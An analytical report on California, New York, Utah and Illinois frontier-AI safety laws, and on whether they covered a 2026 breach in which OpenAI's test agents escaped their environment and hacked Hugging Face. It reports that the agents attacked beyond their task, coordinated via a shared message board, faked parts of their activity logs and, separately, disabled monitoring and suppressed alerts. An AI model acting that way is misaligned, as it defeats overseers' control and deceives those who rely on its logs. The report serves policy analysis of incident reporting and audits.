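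The bill passed its last Assembly committee by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, the full Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy. The number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine since the Senate's earlier vote, even though Wiener had softened the bill.

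### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI, also supported it. Hinton argued that nobody, himself included, had predicted how far AI would advance, and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth", as quoted in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener made the more modest argument that the bill would make companies keep safety promises they had already made voluntarily. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*.

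OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models so that anyone can download and adapt them, and its more specific concern was that the bill would discourage this. The Assembly committee correctly replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies a developer controlled, so nobody would have to build a remote off switch into a downloadable model. But before release, a developer also had to consider whether copies modified by other people might cause a critical harm. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model if it misjudges that risk, while a company that has published the weights cannot. Supporters could reply that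 this difference in danger justifies more care before publishing the weights of the most powerful models, but the requirement would still have put open developers at a disadvantage.

The most unusual opposition came from Congress. On 15 August, the day of the amendments, eight Democratic House members from California wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill if it passed. They were Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Khanna thought the bill would stifle innovation. The letter called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That was a fair description in August 2024, since no model was known to have caused a disaster of the kind the bill described. But Wiener wanted the rules in place before such a model existed, so the lack of one could not show whether he was right.

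### Newsom's argument

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers should adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face clear consequences. He also acknowledged that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate.

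Newsom first argued that cost and compute are poor guides to danger. A small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one or more so, and a law that covered only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so placed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He concluded that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

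Wiener replied that Newsom was criticising the bill both for doing too little and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Both criticisms can be true, because a bad measure of danger can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. But they point towards different laws. To catch small but dangerous models, the state would have had to regulate many more developers, including the startups that the $100 million floor protected. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, and he did not explain how to cover those models without doing so.

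Newsom's argument that regulation should depend on how a system is used makes sense for one that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment, because the setting determines who can be hurt. It is much weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Someone planning a biological attack may use the same general-purpose chatbot as a student revising for an exam, and the company can do most to prevent the attack before it releases the model. Covering "basic functions" was also less of a burden than Newsom implied, because developers had to carry out their main assessment for each model and did not have to repeat it for each new ordinary use.

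Newsom's objection about small models was stronger. The agency could have adjusted the compute figures every year, a provision he did not mention, but it could never have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million. That minimum was a political choice, made to reassure smaller companies. The bill would have answered his objection better if it had let the agency set lower limits for specialised models, as Biden's order did for models trained on biological data.

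Newsom also pointed to work already under way, including the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks. That work turned out to be a weak reason to wait, because the institute was renamed in 2025 and later declined. The bill had the same weakness, since it required the state's rules for auditors to be consistent with the institute's guidance.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley would help the state develop workable safeguards. The group released its final report on 17 June 2025, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, and Wiener used it as the basis for SB 53. In the nearly nine months between the veto and the report, OpenAI released o1, which had a time horizon of 40 minutes. GPT-5,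 with a horizon of three hours, followed in August, before a new bill reached Newsom.

The group's work made the next bill, SB 53, easier to pass, but it did not produce a replacement for compute as the trigger. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom could defend signing it because it mainly requires companies to disclose information, and a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. This suggests that SB 1047's heavier duties mattered more to the veto than its threshold did, even though much of the veto message was about the threshold.

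### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach under SB 53. Wiener, who was running for Congress by then, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

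The first condition is that a covered model was involved. OpenAI's newest models very probably met both the compute and cost thresholds, although the company does not publish the figures. The original compute threshold of 10^26 operations would still have applied, because the agency's first update was not due until January 2027.

The bill exempted training and reasonable evaluation from the checks that developers had to make before release, but not from incident reporting, so it would not have mattered that the agents were taking a test.

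The bill listed four kinds of event that could count as a safety incident, and the breach fits two of them well. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI had asked its agents to solve a test, not to attack another company. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which describes the escape from the test environment.

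An incident on the list counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", which meant mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. Nothing of that size happened at Hugging Face, but the bill did not require the harm to happen. The attorney general could therefore have argued that hundreds of agents committing computer crimes without supervision had made a much larger attack more likely. OpenAI could have answered that the breach revealed an existing danger and did not increase it, and that breaking into a company that hosts AI models is very different from attacking a power grid.

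The attorney general's reading seems better, because a bill that required reports within 72 hours was plainly meant to catch warnings before a disaster. But no court interpreted the definition, and OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether it applied. Wiener's claim is therefore plausible, but less certain than he made it sound.

If the definition applied, the 72-hour reporting deadline might have alerted the state to the problem before the July attack. The 72 hours began when a developer had facts that supported a reasonable belief in an incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Whether that would have started the 72 hours depends on what the company knew at the time, which outside investigators did not establish.

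Enforcement would have been weaker than the deadline suggests. After the August amendments, a developer that failed to report an incident faced a fine only if the failure itself caused harm or amounted to an imminent threat. The breach could have exposed OpenAI to a fine more directly, since damage to another company's property counted as harm. But the attorney general would first have had to prove that OpenAI broke one of its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and most of those duties also concerned the risk of critical harm.

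### What the veto may have cost

It is much harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI already controlled the agents but had trouble recognising what they were doing. The protocol and the duty of reasonable care might have led the company to build a better test environment, or only to document the existing one.

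Audits are the strongest part of the supporters' case. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the breach because OpenAI gave them access. They examined only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the lack of attention to OpenAI's "organizational failures". SB 1047 would have required an auditor to assess the company's internal controls and given the auditor a legal right to see unredacted material. But the company would still have chosen and paid the auditor. The first annual audit could have taken place at any time in 2026, so it might not have happened before July, and the state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 2027.

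A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by "very roughly" two years. The veto delayed requirements for safety protocols and incident reports by one year, since SB 1047's would have begun in January 2025 and SB 53's began in January 2026. The delay for audits is longer because SB 53 does not require them, so two years is a reasonable guess for the package as a whole.

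The estimate assumes that the law would have worked as written. Companies could have challenged it in court, and the legislature could have weakened or postponed it before the first audits. The additional year would at least have shown officials which definitions were too vague, including the definition of an incident, while models were less capable and mistakes did less harm.

Newsom's office responded to the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which a spokeswoman described as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Most members of Congress who had signed the 2024 letter declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said it was better to regulate AI at the federal level, and that he had called for an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method he blamed for the breach.

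A single national rule would have clear advantages, since a state can do little about developers elsewhere and companies would have one set of duties to follow. But Khanna could have supported both. Under its own terms, Wiener's bill would not apply wherever federal law overrode it, so California could have enforced it until Congress acted. By the time of the breach, 22 months after the veto, Congress had not passed a general AI law.

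## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener had introduced it on 7 January, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. That pace is fast for an American legislature. GPT-5, the best public model when Newsom signed, had a time horizon of about three hours.

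SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage severe risks and then do what they said they would. It was a little over six months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

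SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model they release, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one would not be fined under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

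"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
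- evade the control of its developer or user.

### What developers must do

A large developer must publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and handles incidents. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. The company can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

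A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The system cards that companies already publish with new models can serve as these reports. The duty applies only when a company lets outsiders use a model, so it does not cover a model that stays inside the company.

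A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

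An incident report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports. The office must review developers' reports, but the law gives it no new power to investigate them, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Separate whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence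 that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

### What the legislature cut

The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. Wiener's bill then changed considerably, and the last large round of amendments came on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, explains that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The main ones were:

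| | Before the amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Incident reports | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
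| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The bill received more votes against it after Wiener weakened it, as SB 1047 had.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), includes letters from both sides. Anthropic said it preferred federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that competition might tempt companies to cut back on voluntary safety work, and that a legal duty on all of them would remove the temptation.

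The trade groups argued that a revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size. The criticism is fair for the safety frameworks but less so for incident reports, which the law requires of every frontier developer, though the lack of fines for smaller ones weakens that duty. The groups also called the 15-day deadline inflexible because a company may not know all the facts by then, but the law already allows a developer to file a short report and amend it later.

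The new condition of actual harm mattered more than the smaller fine, because it determined which events the state would learn about. The fine is the most visible cut, but neither $1 million nor $10 million is a large sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

### The breach

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model.

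Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. In a fuller report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). According to Mission Local, METR's independent report found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

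The direct damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages.

### Was the breach a critical safety incident?

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the breach with each of them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group.

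One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so it would not qualify even if the agents had reached OpenAI's weights. Even if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft injured or killed someone, or caused harm on a catastrophic scale.

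Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The breach involved access to five datasets and no injuries, far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The law also covers loss of control of a frontier model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. Hundreds of agents attacking another company against their developer's wishes is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. Without the injury requirement, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the breach.

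The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Agents that try every available method of solving a task are not necessarily deceiving anyone, and the public did not yet know whether these agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's finding about the faked logs a month later makes the case for deception much stronger.

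SB 53's exception for evaluations probably did not apply. It covers only the deception category of incidents, and only tests designed to produce deception, although Mission Local describes the law's reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack within a closed environment, and was not trying to make them deceive their supervisors or attack a real company.

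Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Every improvement in a model's abilities increases its potential for harm to some extent, and they thought an intrusion with limited costs was far from mass casualties. But the condition concerns what an incident shows about risk and does not require a disaster. The breach involved two of the behaviours in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control. It also showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate in both.

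Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That was the more natural reading of the law on the facts then public, but he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. Given the evidence of faked logs, a lawyer could credibly argue that OpenAI did have to report. No court has decided whether it did.

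### What a report would have added

Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would have learned little from a report on the breach itself. OpenAI announced the incident the day after it traced the attack to its own agents, and its announcement contained more than the few lines the law requires.

A wider definition would have been more useful for incidents that companies did not publicise. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and Reuters reported in September that the company's agents had also hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI has since told California investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but according to the state it had publicly disclosed only 27. Most of these were probably minor, but even brief reports of the early ones would have given a regulator reason to ask questions before July.

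Arnold and Llerena argue that SB 53 has the order backwards. A company must judge whether an incident involved deception and revealed a greater risk of catastrophe before it has to report anything, though reporting is meant to help the government find that out. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose safety and security failures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if no one was injured. They also want an agency with limited power to revise these rules and demand further information.

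The Office of Emergency Services replied to such criticism that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many reports could hide the important ones, and the Assembly had estimated that the office's work might cost millions of dollars a year even under the narrow definition. But 80 incidents at one company is a manageable number, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events in regular batches. Since a report takes only a few lines, it is hard to justify a threshold anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

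The confidential summaries about internal use might have revealed something sooner, since the breach happened during an internal test. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for doing fewer or less rigorous assessments. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a company to explain in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and to follow that framework. A vague framework would still leave the company considerable freedom. The law lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries with them.

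Whistleblowers would have faced a similar obstacle. For SB 53 to protect them, an OpenAI employee worried about the irregular activity in May would have needed reason to believe that it pointed to a catastrophic danger or that the company had broken SB 53. The employee's job would also have had to include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but it mainly protects those who report a violation of law.

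### The hearing and the case for updating the law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Setting thresholds that no company had yet met is reasonable in a law about future dangers, as long as they also cover the warning signs.

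OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be stronger, according to Mission Local. This was a partial reversal. The company had openly fought SB 1047, but the Assembly committee's summary of positions on SB 53 does not list it as a supporter or an opponent. OpenAI lobbied less directly in 2025. That August, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a testing agreement with the federal government.

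SB 53 contains a limited version of that idea. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to change its mind. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that disclose incidents voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A stricter rule would apply to OpenAI's competitors too.

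Newsom's office is right that the law provides for updates. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider federal and international thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check that it applies.

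But the definition of a critical safety incident is not on the department's list, so the review does not cover the part of the law that failed in July. The department also cannot change the definitions itself, because any change has to go through the legislature. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but the September amendments removed that power.

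The August hearing came three weeks before the legislature's deadline for passing bills in 2026, and no amendment to the incident definition appears to have passed. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the breach. If the four-month doubling time held, time horizons would grow about 20-fold over that period. The legislature can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

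In their November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the basic design of SB 53, which they call "trust but verify". Companies decide how to manage risks because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The researchers also write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their main recommendations are that California build up the outside organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

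The report's contributors know the law well, but several have ties to the institutions it discusses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. These ties are a reason for some caution about their support for the law's general approach, but less so about their call for fuller incident reports, which would create more work for all three organizations.

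Legislators had anticipated an event like the Hugging Face breach. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the law requires companies to plan for internal models that get around oversight. But legislators limited the reporting of such events to satisfy the bill's opponents.

### California v. OpenAI

Other officials could investigate without SB 53. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

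California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, about four months after the breach, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

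The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, both far older than the AI industry. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law, part of California's Civil Code since 1872, lets the state stop activities that interfere with rights shared by a community.

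Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

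The complaint also refers to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That seems closer to SB 53's deception category than the July breach does. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

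Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and a related false advertising law, by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

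SB 53 could still matter to such a case. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework or misrepresent its compliance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. If those include its published safety framework, the potential fines could be much larger, because SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

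OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI companies have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These disclosures are a good argument for industry-wide rules, but they do not refute the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which depends on what the company said and knew.

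Suing was a difficult political decision for the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August finding that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

The old laws applied to the breach because they do not depend on a particular description of AI. But courts act after the damage and often take years. California's best-known public nuisance case, which local governments brought against makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and settled in 2019. A judge can order temporary changes much earlier, but the state would first have to show that it is likely to win, and by its own account OpenAI still has most of the evidence.

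## New York, Illinois and the move to outside audits

Lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of each large developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that follow the same model.

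### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The first version was closer to the vetoed SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

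Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would change it. New York governors often agree on amendments with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature passes them early in the next session. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced much of the bill's text with language from SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and defined a large company as one with more than $500 million in revenue. They also replaced the definition of an incident, which had resembled SB 1047's, with the one in SB 53.

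New York went further than California in a few ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, administers the law and can write rules to carry it out. Large developers must identify themselves and their responsible contacts to the state and help pay for the law's administration, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. Registration was due from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

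The negotiation therefore delayed the law as well as removing some of its content. The June 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it. If Hochul had signed it without negotiating changes, New York would have had a law in force, with a wider definition of an incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In return for the delay, companies got nearly the same rules in the two states.

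### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former sales manager at Google, proposed a similar law in Utah for the 2026 session. His bill, HB 286, used the threshold of 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), these developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Fiefia also wanted child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

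A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and viewed it as "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

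HB 286 would mostly have required disclosure, as SB 53 does. If the White House considered even that unfixable, it was probably objecting to any state regulation of frontier models, and no amendment could have satisfied it. Its letter worked because Republicans control the Utah legislature. The administration's general opposition to state AI laws had much less influence on the Democrats who run Illinois.

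Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, starting in January, so a bill that fails in one session usually has to wait until the next. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027. In June, he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He won despite having defied the White House, though a single primary is little evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

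### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois legislators announced Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

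New York and Illinois moved quickly partly because they copied definitions that California had already spent two years arguing over. They also copied California's mistakes, including a weak definition of an incident. Ten days after Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, Hugging Face disclosed a breach that exposed this weakness, and three legislatures now have to correct it instead of one.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
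|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | No | Every year |

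The audits are the main addition. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York, which lack them, have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, which covers the safety framework, the transparency report for each new model, the summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements where possible. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given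 responsible senior staff enough authority.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act requires a narrower audit. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. The auditor also does not certify that a model is safe. As in California, the company writes its own framework and the law sets no minimum standard for it, so an honest auditor could approve a company that follows a weak one.

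An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results. No state official has to approve the auditor in advance, so the attorney general would have to go to court to challenge a poor choice.

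The auditor has the right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. SB 1047 would have entitled California's attorney general to the unredacted report.

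A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. There is no fine for a bad report, but it could help the attorney general prove that the company broke its framework, which is punishable by a fine.

### Why the audits start in 2028

Levi and colleagues say the late start gives companies time to build compliance programmes. The text provides another reason, since Illinois's duty to write and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028 and an auditor would have little to check before then.

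Neither reason is very convincing for the largest companies, which have had to publish and follow frameworks in California since January 2026. The six companies that signed the White House Accord also promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. Finding auditors who understand frontier models may be the harder problem because few organisations do this work, but a shorter delay would have given others more reason to start.

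The first audits come almost 18 months after the signing. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 22-fold in that period. The audit can adapt to such changes better than a fixed list of tests could, because developers must review their frameworks every year. But each audit will mostly cover a company's past decisions about models it has already released.

### California's verifiers and auditor registry

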